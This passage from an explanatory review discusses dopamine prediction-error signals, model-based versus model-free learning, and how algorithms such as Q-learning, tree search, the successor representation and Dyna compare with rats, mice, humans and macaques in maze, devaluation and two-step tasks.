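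Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum while a mouse made its choice biased it towards repeating that choice after the same sound. Stimulation at the time of the outcome did not. Mice whose dopamine cells projecting to the tail were destroyed before training learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. However, a mouse could not learn the right choice from this signal alone, because the signal would strengthen wrong choices as readily as right ones. Greenstreet and colleagues therefore propose that reward errors first lead the mouse to the rewarded action, and action errors then stabilise it through repetition. In this second stage, repetition strengthens the action, whereas Thorndike credited that effect to reward. An action that depended only on repetition should persist after its reward is devalued, as habits do.

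### What the animal takes its situation to be

The temporal-difference equation does not specify what counts as a state, and sometimes the state that matters is hidden. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) gave mice two ports. One delivered water 75% of the time and the other never did, and the two switched without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. A simple model-free learner lowers the value of the left port after each failure there, but learns nothing about the right port until it tries that one. A mouse that understands the arrangement can treat each failure on the left as evidence that the right port now delivers water.

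Bayes' rule shows how fast a mouse's belief should change. If a mouse is 95% sure that the left port is the one more likely to give water, a first failure lowers its confidence to 83%, a second to 54% and a third to 23%, ignoring the small chance of a switch during those trials. On average, the mice took about two and a half trials to change ports. Models that update beliefs this way fitted the choices of the five mice much better than the standard model did, and they also matched dopamine in the accumbens better than the alternatives. A learner that has already inferred that the right port is now the better one should be less surprised by water there, so its prediction error is smaller.

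Behaviour alone gives less reason to prefer the belief-based account. Qü and colleagues also tested a model-free learner that raises the value of one port when the other gives less reward than expected. This learner behaves much like a Bayesian learner, and it also outperformed the standard model, though by a smaller margin. But it works only because its designers built in the fact that one port becomes better when the other becomes worse.

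Animals that face the same task may also divide it into different states. Liebana and colleagues found that some of their mice learned to make one choice when they saw a pattern on a particular side of the screen, and the other choice when they did not. These mice were about equally accurate on both sides, so both patterns predicted water about equally well, but dopamine in the outer dorsal striatum responded mainly to the pattern they used. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues, 2024), mice had to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound, under rules that changed without notice. After the final change, many reverted to a favourite spout. At first, sounds for which that spout was correct evoked more dopamine in the ventral striatum than sounds for the other spout, but the difference faded as the mice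 learned the new rule.

These results are still consistent with a prediction error, but one that depends on how the animal has learned to see the task. Liebana and colleagues reproduced their results with a deep neural network, in which errors changed both how the network represented the screen and how it responded. Standard models, in which the states are given in advance, did not reproduce them. Reward learning can therefore do more than attach values to states the animal already distinguishes, although learning to distinguish two patterns is still far from learning to plan.

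The theory of distributional coding also changes the equation's assumption that each state has a single predicted value. Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard proposed in 2020 that dopamine cells vary in how much weight they give to positive and negative prediction errors. Suppose that a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A cell that weights both kinds of error equally settles on a prediction of 0.5. A cell that weights positive errors three times as heavily settles at 0.75, and one with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. At 0.75, three times the average positive error equals the average negative error, so the prediction stops shifting on average. Together, such cells represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

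In recordings from mice that received rewards of various sizes, cells differed in the reward size at which their response changed from a dip to a burst. Random noise could produce such differences, but the cells' reversal points in one half of the trials predicted those in the other half. The idea that cells differ in this way extends the prediction-error theory, and most of the evidence against that theory applies equally to the extension. Such differences would help an animal choose between a safe path and a risky one, but not work out where either path leads.

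### Dopamine in a maze with moving barriers

Most of these tasks put only one action between a cue and its reward, so they give researchers little chance to see value move back along a route. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (Krausz, Comrie and colleagues, 2023) measured accumbens dopamine in ten rats on a triangular platform with a drinking port at each corner. Pillars and movable barriers divided the platform into 49 hexagonal spaces. The ports gave rewards with different probabilities, such as 90%, 50% and 10%. After every 50 to 70 trips, the experimenters either changed these probabilities or moved a barrier, which made at least one route shorter and another longer. The rats responded by favouring ports that were closer and gave rewards more often.

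When a rat first reached a space that a barrier used to fill, dopamine surged about as much as it did at a reward. The surge was much smaller or absent at a newly blocked space. This difference counts against the idea that dopamine signals every failed prediction, because the rat's map was out of date in both cases. The surge may instead reflect the value of a new opportunity, but Krausz and colleagues want data from more barrier moves before settling on an explanation.

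Dopamine also rose as the rats ran towards a port, and rose higher if the port was likely to give a reward. At each point in the maze, the level roughly matched the expected reward, discounted by the remaining distance. Krausz and colleagues could therefore use dopamine to track how value changed from one run to the next. When a rat got a single reward in a series of failures on the same route, a bump in dopamine appeared near the port and moved further back along the route on later runs. This is the pattern in the table for path 1, and there had been little clear evidence for it before.

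The whole slope also rose or fell after a single outcome, which the one-step rule cannot explain. A variant called TD(λ) keeps a fading memory of recently visited states, so one reward can update a whole route at once. But no single rate of fading produced both the gradual movement of the bump and the sudden shift of the slope. Even the longest memory covers only the route the rat has just taken, and Krausz and colleagues found that reward affected dopamine on other routes too. If a rat found water at a port and next approached it by a different route, dopamine was already higher on the part of the new route that the previous one did not include. In the three-path maze, this would mean that food at the end of path 1 raises the value of the first squares of path 2 before the rat tries them again.

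A model that combined one-step learning with knowledge of the maze explained both dopamine and the rats' turns better than either part alone. For each space, the model stored how often the rat had recently gone on to visit each port, so a change at one port could alter the values of all the spaces that led there. This is a simple world model that can be used without searching through possible routes. The results are therefore good evidence that knowledge of the maze affects dopamine values, but not that the rats planned.

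### Why dopamine ramps up before an expected reward

The original theory does not easily explain ramps, which are steady rises in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward. After many runs down path 1, every error is zero, so dopamine should stay flat. Krausz and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that ramps signal value itself, perhaps to motivate the animal, and that only the bursts signal errors. Others still interpret ramps as errors by assuming that animals forget values between runs or are uncertain of their location.

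Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, argue that ramps arise when a model-based system trains stored values. Their agent has values that it learns slowly from errors, V_TD, and values that it infers quickly from a world model, V_MB. It mixes the two when it estimates the next state, but uses only the stored value for the current one:

δ = r + γ[kV_MB(next state) + (1 − k)V_TD(next state)] − V_TD(current state)

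The weight k, which was set at 0.5, is the share given to the model. The two states are treated differently because the error is used to correct the stored value, so it has to measure how far that value is from the best available estimate. With inferred values on both sides of the comparison, the agent learned more slowly than one with no world model, because the inferred values hid the mistakes in the stored ones.

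The eight-step Path 3 of the example maze shows how this produces a ramp. Suppose the rat has just discovered the food and can infer the value of every square from its distance, but all its stored values are still 0. The error on the first step is 0.24, half the inferred value of the start. It grows with each step and reaches 0.45 on the seventh, just before the food. As the stored values approach the inferred values over many runs, the errors shrink and the ramp flattens.

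This agrees with experiments in which mice ran back and forth along a track with a reward at each end. According to Priestley and Akam, Guru and colleagues reported in 2020 that ramps appeared within a few runs in a new place, faded over long training and returned when the rewards changed. The mice ran well long before the ramps faded, which makes sense if inferred values guided them while the stored values were still being learned. The model also reproduces the rapid changes across routes in the maze used by Krausz and colleagues.

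The evidence so far comes from simulations of existing data, and some findings fit less well. Krausz and colleagues point to earlier work in which dopamine release ramped up while the firing of midbrain dopamine cells apparently did not. If that is generally true, an error computed in the midbrain cannot be the source of the ramps, but Guru and colleagues did report ramps in the midbrain cells. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), Floeder, Jeong and colleagues found ramps in mice only when the pause between trials was short compared with the trial itself. Priestley and Akam's simulated runs end at the goal, with no such pause. Their clearest untested prediction is that silencing the fibres from the frontal cortex to the ventral tegmental area should abolish ramps and slow the growth of stored values.

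Dopamine signals now seem to reflect an animal's world model, although neuroscientists have often treated dopamine as the brain's model-free learning signal. This is compatible with the temporal-difference rule, which describes how an error changes a stored value but allows the estimates that enter the error to come from a world model. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a finding that devaluing a food immediately reduces the dopamine response to it, before the animal could have relearned its value by trial and error. In people, Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, concluded that dopamine also aids the inference that guides model-free learning. Priestley and Akam suggest thinking of stored values as a long-term memory for value that both experience and the world model can update.

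In their account, though, the simulated agent already has a world model that includes the distances between places before it finds any reward, and dopamine only copies what the agent infers into stored values. The sensory errors that Costa and colleagues measured could help an animal build such a model by teaching it which events follow which. The animal would still need to be able to combine these links into a route. Dopamine might train that ability too, for instance by adjusting the connections of a network in the prefrontal cortex.

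## Which learning algorithms can find a detour?

Some learning algorithms can cope with both kinds of change that a rat may face in the three-path maze, and others with only one. In reward revaluation, only the food changes, by moving or losing its appeal. In transition revaluation, the only change is that an action no longer leads where it used to, as when a barrier closes a path. Experimenters can test responses to the same two changes without a maze, by devaluing a food or by breaking the link between a lever and its pellet.

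Suppose that four agents, each with a different algorithm, have learned the maze thoroughly and value the first steps onto paths 1, 2 and 3 at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.48. To keep the arithmetic simple, they cannot turn round, and a run ends at the food box or at a barrier. The discount factor is still 0.9 and the learning rate is still 0.5. In one test, the experimenter moves the food to the fourth square of path 3, then puts the agent on that square and in the empty box, so that it learns about both without having walked there. In the other test, a barrier closes the shared last step, and the agent can only discover it by running into it.

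### Q-learning

Q-learning stores a value for every action in every state. After each step, the agent corrects the value of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" is the highest value of any action a′ available there. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, calculated for an action instead of a state.

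When the agent first meets the barrier on path 1, the value of the last step falls from 1 to 0.5. No other value changes, so the agent takes path 1 again. The correction moves back one square per run, and the value of path 1 at the start drops below that of path 2 only after the fourth failure. The agent then takes path 2 and runs into the same barrier five times in a row. It tries paths 1 and 2 once more each, then takes path 3 on its twelfth run.

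The same thing happens if the food moves. An empty box changes the stored values in the same way as a barrier. Putting the agent on the new food square does not help, because it took no step to get there. The agent finds the food by accident on its twelfth run, while going down path 3. A fading memory of recent squares, as in TD(λ), would make this faster, but failures on path 1 would still not lower the value of path 2.

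SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the value of the best action. Jensen shows the difference with agents that walk beside a cliff and act at random 30% of the time. The Q-learning agent learns to walk right along the edge, which would be the best route if it never acted at random. The SARSA agent keeps a safe distance because its values take its random steps into account.

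### Tree search

A tree-search agent uses its world model to follow the consequences of each possible move forward:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max[r′ + γ max(r″ + …)]

Here r′ and r″ are the rewards that the model predicts for the next two moves. The agent does not adjust any long-run values. When it runs into the barrier, it deletes one entry from its model, the step from the junction to the food. Before its second run it searches again and finds that paths 1 and 2 both end at the junction, where there is no food, while path 3 is still worth 0.48, so it takes path 3. If the food moves, the agent changes two reward entries, and the search gives path 3 a value of 0.73 and the other paths 0.

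A full search of this maze takes only 16 simulated steps, but searching a city requires some way to ignore most routes. A*, a widely used method, always extends the route with the smallest sum of distance covered so far and estimated distance left. Tree search also depends on an accurate model. If the maze is rearranged, an agent with no stored values to fall back on may choose badly until it has explored enough to correct its model.

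### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation in 1993 as a compromise between stored values and search. The agent stores a table, M, that predicts how often it will visit each square after each move, with later visits counting for less. It separately stores a list, w, of the reward on each square. To value a move, it multiplies each predicted visit by the reward on that square and adds up the results, or in matrix form:

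V = Mw

For the first moves in the example maze, three columns of M look like this:

| First move | Junction | Fourth square of path 3 | Food box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto path 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Onto path 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Onto path 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

When the reward in the food box is 1, the last column gives the familiar values. When the food moves to the fourth square of path 3, the agent changes two numbers in w, and the middle column gives the new values. The agent then goes straight to path 3 without searching. Similarly, an agent whose table links a lever to a pellet would stop pressing as soon as the pellet became worthless. An animal can therefore be sensitive to devaluation without simulating anything when it chooses.

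The agent learns M by the same method that other agents use for values. After each move it corrects the whole row for that move:

M(move, x) ← M(move, x) + α[1 if the move led to x, otherwise 0, + γM(next move, x) − M(move, x)]

This rule adapts slowly to the barrier. When the agent runs into it, only the row for the last step changes. The rows for the first moves keep predicting that paths 1 and 2 lead to the food box until the agent has run those paths again. Since the box holds the only reward, the values in its column shrink by the same amounts as the Q-values did, and the agent again reaches path 3 on its twelfth run.

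Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, confirmed both results in simulated versions of Tolman's mazes. They let an agent explore at random, then repeatedly placed it on a rewarded square. It took the shortest route to that square on its first attempt. For the detour, they placed a trained agent next to a new barrier until it had learned that the way was closed. When returned to the start, the agent still headed for the barrier, whatever its learning rate and other settings, because the table stores long-run predictions and does not record which single steps they depend on.

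A successor agent could still pass Tolman and Honzik's test if running into a barrier were unpleasant. The collision would put a negative reward on the junction, and the agent would use M to immediately lower the values of both paths that lead there. In the example, any penalty above about 0.37 makes path 3 the best choice. The agent can adjust without searching because the penalty represents the blocked route as a change in reward.

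### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the early 1990s, stores values as Q-learning does and also trains them between real steps. The agent recalls a past step or simulates one with its world model, then applies the Q-learning rule as if it had just taken that step. Neuroscientists suspect that replay in the hippocampus may train an animal's values in a similar way.

After its first collision, a Dyna agent can rehearse the seven different steps in paths 1 and 2, starting at the barrier and working back to the start. Three sweeps, or 21 updates, lower the value of path 1 to 0.33 and that of path 2 to 0.47, just below the value of path 3. The agent therefore takes path 3 on its second run, although it has never failed on path 2. If it rehearsed the steps in random order, it would usually need many more updates. It also has to stop rehearsing the old memory in which the last step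 led to food, because each repetition would raise the values again.

| Algorithm | What it stores for this maze | Work at the moment of choice | First run down path 3 after the food moves | First run down path 3 after the barrier appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 15 action values | Compares 3 values | 12th | 12th |
| Tree search | 15 steps, 14 rewards | Simulates up to 16 steps | 1st | 2nd |
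| Successor representation | 210 predicted visits, 14 rewards | Multiplies 3 rows of M by w | 1st | 12th |
| Dyna | 15 action values and a memory or model of the steps | Compares 3 values | 1st, after enough rehearsal | 2nd, after enough rehearsal |

The successor representation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of places. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, Q-learning stores 400 action values, while a successor table has 10,000 entries even if it only links cells to cells. Dyna does its computing before the choice, so it can act quickly, but an agent that has had no time to rehearse behaves like a plain Q-learner.

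### Repairing the successor representation

Russek and colleagues proposed two ways to make the successor representation cope with barriers. The first agent, SR-MB, stores how often each square directly follows each other square, in a table T, and rebuilds M from it before every choice:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

The term I counts the agent's current square as a visit, as Russek and colleagues do in their version of M. The next term covers squares one step away, the term after that covers squares two steps away, and so on. When the agent learns that the last step is closed, it changes one row of T, and every prediction that depended on that step changes too, so SR-MB solves the detour. A network with one unit per square could calculate the sum by letting activity spread along its connections, without comparing separate routes.

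SR-MB can still miss a larger reward, because T records what the agent used to do. Russek and colleagues showed this in a simulation where an agent learned to walk from two starting points to a reward, always moving away from the bottom right corner. They then placed the agent on a larger reward in that corner. From its old starting point, it still headed for the smaller reward, because the rebuilt table predicted that it would never visit the corner. Unlike SR-MB, which is model-based but does not plan, a tree-search agent considers what it could do as well as what it usually does, so it would find the larger reward.

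The original successor representation also fails this test. The same weakness limits it even when only the reward changes. It solved the example maze because the agent had already learned what follows the first step onto path 3. If the food had moved to a side alley that the agent always passed without entering, M would have predicted no visits there. Jensen gives a similar case, in which an agent that had learned to turn right ignored a large new reward in the bottom left corner.

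SR-Dyna is a more complete fix. Like Dyna, it rehearses remembered steps, but it uses them to correct its predictions of future visits instead of its value estimates. It also assumes that the agent will take the best next action under the current rewards. After 10,000 rehearsed steps, it solved the larger-reward case, the detour and the latent-learning maze. With too little rehearsal, it failed the detour but still found food that had appeared in a known place, while ordinary Dyna failed all three tests under the same condition.

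People show some of this unevenness. Jensen cites a 2017 study by Ida Momennejad and colleagues in which people made a short sequence of choices. They adapted more readily when rewards changed than when an action began to lead somewhere else. A pure tree-search agent should adapt to both changes equally well, but SR-Dyna would have more trouble with the second if it had too little time to rehearse.

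### Rats and people among moving barriers

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) compared nine rats and 18 people with simulated agents in the Tartarus maze (*Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*). The rats ran on a platform two metres square, made of 100 removable tiles, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset. A hidden goal stayed in the same position relative to a dark curtain along one side. The rats got chocolate milk for waiting there for five seconds, and the people got money. Virtual fog hid all but the neighbouring tiles from the people, so they could not see the layout in advance.

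Once the rats and people could find the goal on the full platform, de Cothi and colleagues removed tiles to leave impassable gaps. They used 25 layouts, with ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each. Later trials on each layout started from places with a more roundabout route to the goal. Both species reached the goal more often in the second five trials than in the first five, and people did better than rats overall. Some rats and some people took a nearly optimal route on their first trial in a new layout.

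The simulated agents used Q-learning, tree search with A*, or the successor representation. To compare them with a rat or person, de Cothi and colleagues led each agent along the path that individual had taken and calculated the probability of each move from the agent's values. The successor-representation agent best fit 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Its total log-likelihood exceeded that of tree search by 538 for the people and 225 for the rats, and Q-learning fit both species worst.

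De Cothi and colleagues then let the agents choose their own routes, simulating each algorithm 100 times for every rat and person. The successor agents' routes were again the most similar in shape to the real routes and lay closest to them overall. However, people's routes were closer to those of tree search in the first five trials on a new layout, when a barrier has just made old predictions wrong and search should help most. The researchers suggest that people later save effort by relying on what they have stored.

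Animals that are good at detours can still resemble the successor agent because it fails only on its first attempts. In this maze, the agent had ten trials to relearn each layout, and it kept a fading memory of recent squares, which speeds up relearning. The fit covers hundreds of trials in which the animal could also learn from experience, so the result is compatible with an animal that sometimes infers a detour at once.

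Other algorithms might have fitted as well or better. De Cothi and colleagues did not include a Dyna agent, because random rehearsal would have made the likelihoods vary from one simulation to the next. Their tree-search agent was also an unusually capable planner. It always had its exact location, corrected its map after every step, and calculated the shortest route to the goal. It reached the goal more often than the rats did and, in the early trials, more often than people did. A rat that planned only a few steps ahead, forgot where some gaps were, or preferred to stay near the edge would also have departed from the shortest route. The study provides strong evidence against flawless planning, but it did not test the successor representation against a more realistic planner.

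### Mice that run round a missing wall

Opening a route can be as informative as closing one, because an animal with an up-to-date map should take the new shortcut, while one that relies on stored values should keep to the old route. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with mice that fled from a loud crash to a shelter. The mice first explored a round platform for 20 minutes, with a 50-centimetre-long wall between the shelter and the threat area, where the crash would later sound. The experimenters then removed the wall and waited for each mouse to enter the threat area.

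After the wall was removed, 42% of the 26 escapes on the left side in a group of eight mice headed for where the end of the wall had been. Mice that had never encountered a wall usually ran straight to the shelter. For the first group, the wall's former edge had evidently become a subgoal, a place to reach on the way to the shelter.

While exploring, these mice had made a few direct runs from the threat area to the edge. In another eight mice, Shamash and colleagues used pulses of light to activate the premotor cortex whenever a mouse began such a run on the left, which made it stop and turn away. These eight mice explored as much as the others and still visited the edge by other routes, but only 13% of their 23 later escapes headed for it. The difference between the two groups is not conclusive with such small numbers, but further groups of eight support it. When mice completed two runs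 to the edge before the interruptions began, 65% of escapes headed for the edge. When the light interrupted only the next stage, from the edge to the shelter, 55% did. The light therefore did not simply make mice avoid the edge, and mice did not have to reach the shelter soon after a run to learn from it.

The mice did more than repeat a rewarded movement. Whether a mouse headed for the missing edge depended on where it stood relative to the wall and the middle of the platform, not on how close it was to the start of an earlier run. Some escaped via the edge from places where the experimenters had blocked every direct run during exploration.

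Shamash and colleagues then ran simulated agents on a grid in four versions of the experiment, 100 times each. After the wall disappeared, Q-learning and successor agents still took the detour, as many mice did. A tree-search agent that immediately corrected its map ran straight to the shelter in 94% of simulations. But another tree-search agent, which changed its map only when most of its last 15 observations of a step agreed, kept taking the old route. Persisting with an outdated detour is therefore weak evidence against search, because an animal may be searching a map it is slow to correct.

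The version in which the mice had explored without a shelter was harder to explain. In an earlier experiment, such mice ran straight to the shelter once it was available and the wall was gone. The successor agent had learned the route around the wall without a reward, so it still took that route in every simulation. The Q-learning agent had learned no useful values and never reached the shelter. The fast tree-search agent ran straight there, but it had also done so in the first version, when many mice did not.

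No single algorithm reproduced both results, so Shamash and colleagues combined two. Their agent used Q-learning when an action had a high enough stored value, and fast tree search when none did. It kept taking the old detour if it had learned one, and otherwise ran straight to the shelter.

The agent needed further changes to match the experiments with interrupted runs. Ordinary Q-learning found long, winding routes around the places where the light had stopped the mice, but real mice did not take these routes. The final agent divided the platform into ten regions and learned the value of moves between them, such as "from the threat area to the edge". It used SARSA, whose values depend on how the agent actually behaves, and it practised direct runs to the edge. This agent reproduced the general pattern in all four versions, assuming it switched to fast search whenever its learned values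 failed to get it to the shelter.

Shamash and colleagues do not claim that any one algorithm matches the mice's behaviour, and they have good reasons. They added each feature to account for results they already had, and did not test the finished agent on a new experiment. Mice needed only one or two runs to learn the edge, while the Q-learning and successor agents needed tens. The fast system may not plan, since an instinct to run straight towards a recently visited shelter would produce the same escapes. Fleeing from a crash may also be less flexible than looking for food, although they cite evidence that rats and mice also prefer familiar routes when seeking rewards.

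### Separating algorithms that make the same choices

With enough rehearsal, Dyna and SR-Dyna can make the same choices in a maze as tree search, so the route alone doesn't show which algorithm an animal uses. But Dyna and SR-Dyna rehearse before the choice, whereas tree search runs when the animal reaches a fork. Russek and colleagues suggest shortening the rest between learning about a change and the next choice, or filling it with a distracting task. This should impair an animal that depends on rehearsal but not one that searches at the fork. Hurrying the animal at the fork should impair the one that searches but not the one that rehearses. If an animal uses SR-Dyna, depriving it of rest should leave it able to cope with moved food but not with a new barrier.

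None of these tests would show whether an animal was born with its search procedure or learned it. Programmers wrote the simulated agents' search procedure, and the agents learned only the map from experience.

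## Which brain circuits act on a goal, and which on habit?

Damage to one small part of a rat's brain can stop the rat forming habits, while damage to a neighbouring part can leave it acting only from habit. Most of the evidence comes from devaluation experiments with rats that press levers for food. These experiments show which regions each kind of control depends on, but not which algorithm those regions run.

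### Two parts of the striatum

The upper striatum has an inner part, near the midline of the brain (the dorsomedial striatum), and an outer part (the dorsolateral striatum). Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, destroyed the outer part in some rats, then trained these and intact rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which encourages habits. They then devalued the sugar for some of the rats by pairing it with illness. Intact rats pressed about as often whether or not they had learned to dislike the sugar, but rats without a dorsolateral striatum pressed less if they had. Damage to the inner part did not have this effect, so the change was not a general result of brain damage.

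Habits also seem to need dopamine in the outer part of the striatum. Faure, Haberland and colleagues (2005) found that rats did not form normal habits after losing the dopamine fibres that run from the midbrain to the dorsal striatum (*Lesion to the Nigrostriatal Dopamine System Disrupts Stimulus-Response Habit Formation*).

In 2005 Yin, Knowlton and Balleine, with Sean Ostlund, reported the opposite effect for the inner part. After training that normally produces goal-directed pressing, rats with damage to the rear of the dorsomedial striatum kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted, and did not adjust when free food made pressing pointless. Temporarily silencing the region with a drug had the same effect, so rats need it when they act as well as when they learn.

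Silencing the outer part in a rat that already has a habit can make the rat sensitive to devaluation again. The rat must have kept its knowledge of what the lever earns, even though that knowledge no longer controlled its pressing. The two parts may also hinder each other. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022), rats learned a fixed sequence of five actions, a task that favours automatic behaviour. Damage to the outer part slowed their learning, while damage to the inner part sped it up.

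### Two parts of the prefrontal cortex

In 2003, researchers found a similar division in the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. They compared ten rats with damage to its prelimbic region, seven with damage to the infralimbic region just below, and ten that had surgery but no brain damage. Every rat earned about 500 rewards by pressing a lever in one box and 50 rewards of a different kind by pressing a lever in another. Before each test, the rats ate as much as they wanted of one of the two rewards.

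| Rats | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | Pressed less for the food they had just eaten | Pressed equally for either food |
| Prelimbic damage | Pressed equally for either food | Pressed equally for either food |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less for the food they had just eaten | Pressed less for the food they had just eaten |

All three groups had learned to press at the same rate, and all ate little of the food they had just filled up on, so the damage had not affected learning in general or appetite. The infralimbic region seems to let a habit override a goal-directed action that the rat could still perform. But the experiment is poor evidence that practice alone produces habits. The rats earned most of their 500 rewards on an interval schedule and all of their 50 rewards on a ratio schedule, so the intact rats' habit could have come from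 the schedule or the extra practice.

The prelimbic region does not seem to store the knowledge permanently. Ostlund and Balleine found in 2005 that damaging it before training abolished sensitivity to devaluation, but damaging it after training did not. *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour* (Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues, 2009) also describes the region's contribution as temporary. The prelimbic region may help the rat learn what pressing the lever earns, and the dorsomedial striatum or another region may use that knowledge later.

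People with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex have a similar difficulty. Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, discuss a study of six such patients who failed to adjust their behaviour when their goal changed. The sample is small, and human and rat prefrontal regions do not correspond exactly.

### Why control might pass to habit

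If an animal has two controllers, something must decide which one chooses the action. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that each controller estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the controller with the more certain estimate takes control. One controller searches a world model, and they linked it to the prefrontal cortex. The other looks up values it has learned model-free, and they linked it to the dorsolateral striatum.

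Early in training, search has the advantage because it can combine everything the animal has observed, while stored values take many runs to spread back from the food. With practice, the stored values become reliable. Search improves too, but constraints such as limited working memory add some error at every simulated step, and practice does not remove it.

An invented example shows how control could then pass from one system to the other. Suppose that after n pellets the uncertainty (variance) of the stored value is 4/n, and that of the searched value is 1/n + 0.01.

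| Pellets earned | Uncertainty of search | Uncertainty of stored value | Controller that chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.040 | Search |
| 300 | 0.013 | 0.013 | Either |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Stored value |

A rat that has earned 100 pellets would therefore stop pressing once it dislikes them, while a rat that has earned 500 would keep pressing, as in Adams's experiments. The theory also explains why rats with two levers and two foods can remain goal-directed after long training. If a rat earns 500 pellets split evenly between two levers, it has earned only 250 from each. The uncertainty for each lever is then 0.014 for search and 0.016 for the stored value, so search still controls the rat's choice.

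Daw and his colleagues also predicted that actions close to the food would stay goal-directed for longer, because a short search builds up less error. Rats in the 2003 prefrontal experiment did visit the food tray less after filling up on the food it held, even in the box where they had practised most. However, prelimbic damage abolished the effect of devaluation on lever pressing but not on tray visits. The visits were therefore more likely a Pavlovian response to the tray than the result of a short search.

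The theory explains the effects of reward schedules less well. *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions* describes mice that trained on ratio and interval schedules in separate settings over the same period. After the reward was devalued, intact mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. The amount of practice alone cannot explain why the same mouse behaved in both ways. Damage to the premotor cortex, a frontal area involved in preparing movements, made the mice habitual in both settings. Studies have also repeatedly failed to produce habits in people through longer training, which is weak evidence against the theory's main prediction.

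### The two-step task

Devaluation can usually test an animal only a few times, because the animal soon learns that the lever no longer brings food. In 2011 Daw and colleagues introduced a task that tests people on every trial. A person first chooses between two pictures, A and B. Picture A usually leads to a blue screen and B to a red one. These common transitions happen on 70% of trials, and on the rest a rare transition leads to the other screen. The person then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

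Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the red screen by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits A with the win and chooses it again. A model-based learner assigns the red screen a higher value and switches to B, which usually leads there.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
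| Rare transition, win | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Common transition, no win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no win | Switches | Repeats first choice |

If both screens had a value of 0.5 and the win raised red to 0.75, the model-based values would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for A and 0.675 for B. These values differ only slightly, so the table shows tendencies rather than what happens on every trial.

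People's choices in the original study fell between the two patterns, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two strategies. But in 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people clearer instructions, with a story that explained the transitions, and those people's choices were almost entirely model-based. Feher da Silva and Hare also showed in simulations that a purely model-based learner with a mistaken model of the task can appear to use both strategies. A choice that looks model-free in this task may therefore reflect a wrong belief about how the pictures and screens are connected.

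The opposite error is also possible, because a model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern if its states include enough of the recent past. For example, it could treat "red was rewarded last time" and "blue was rewarded last time" as separate states, and learn that choosing B tends to be rewarded in the first and choosing A in the second. It would then switch to B after a rare transition to a rewarded red screen, without working out where B leads. This strategy needs long practice and fails if the transitions change.

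The standard task never includes such a change, so this learner can remain hard to distinguish from a model-based one. A successor representation would also pass, because only the rewards change. The task is therefore more like moving the food in the three-path maze than closing a path.

### Recordings from macaques

The most detailed evidence on what single neurons do during this task comes from Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*. They recorded 661 neurons from four brain regions in two macaques. Two regions were in the frontal cortex, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on the outer surface. The other two were the caudate and the putamen, regions of the striatum that correspond roughly to the inner and outer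 parts of the rat's dorsal striatum.

Each second-stage picture gave a high, medium or low reward, and kept its level for at least five to nine trials. In simulations, a model-based agent earned 1.30 units of reward per trial, a model-free agent 1.24 and a random one 1.00, so the monkeys gained only a little by using a model. Their choices were still mainly model-based. After a high reward, they repeated their first choice more often if the transition had been common, and after a low reward, they repeated it more often if the transition had been rare.

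The anterior cingulate carried the strongest signals about both rewards and transitions. Firing in 30% of its neurons followed the model-based value of an option but not its model-free value, compared with 23% in the caudate and about 10% expected by chance. Another 18% of cingulate neurons followed both values, far more than in the other regions. Population activity in the cingulate and caudate reflected model-based values more than half a second before the options appeared.

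When a monkey chose A and arrived where A usually leads, caudate activity was more positively related to the value of A than to the value of B. After a rare transition, when the monkey chose A but arrived where B usually leads, activity rose with the value of B and fell with the value of A. This difference appeared within about 0.4 seconds of a change in background colour that revealed the transition. Miranda and colleagues take this as evidence that the caudate uses knowledge of the task's structure, and argue that the signal is not an ordinary reward prediction error.

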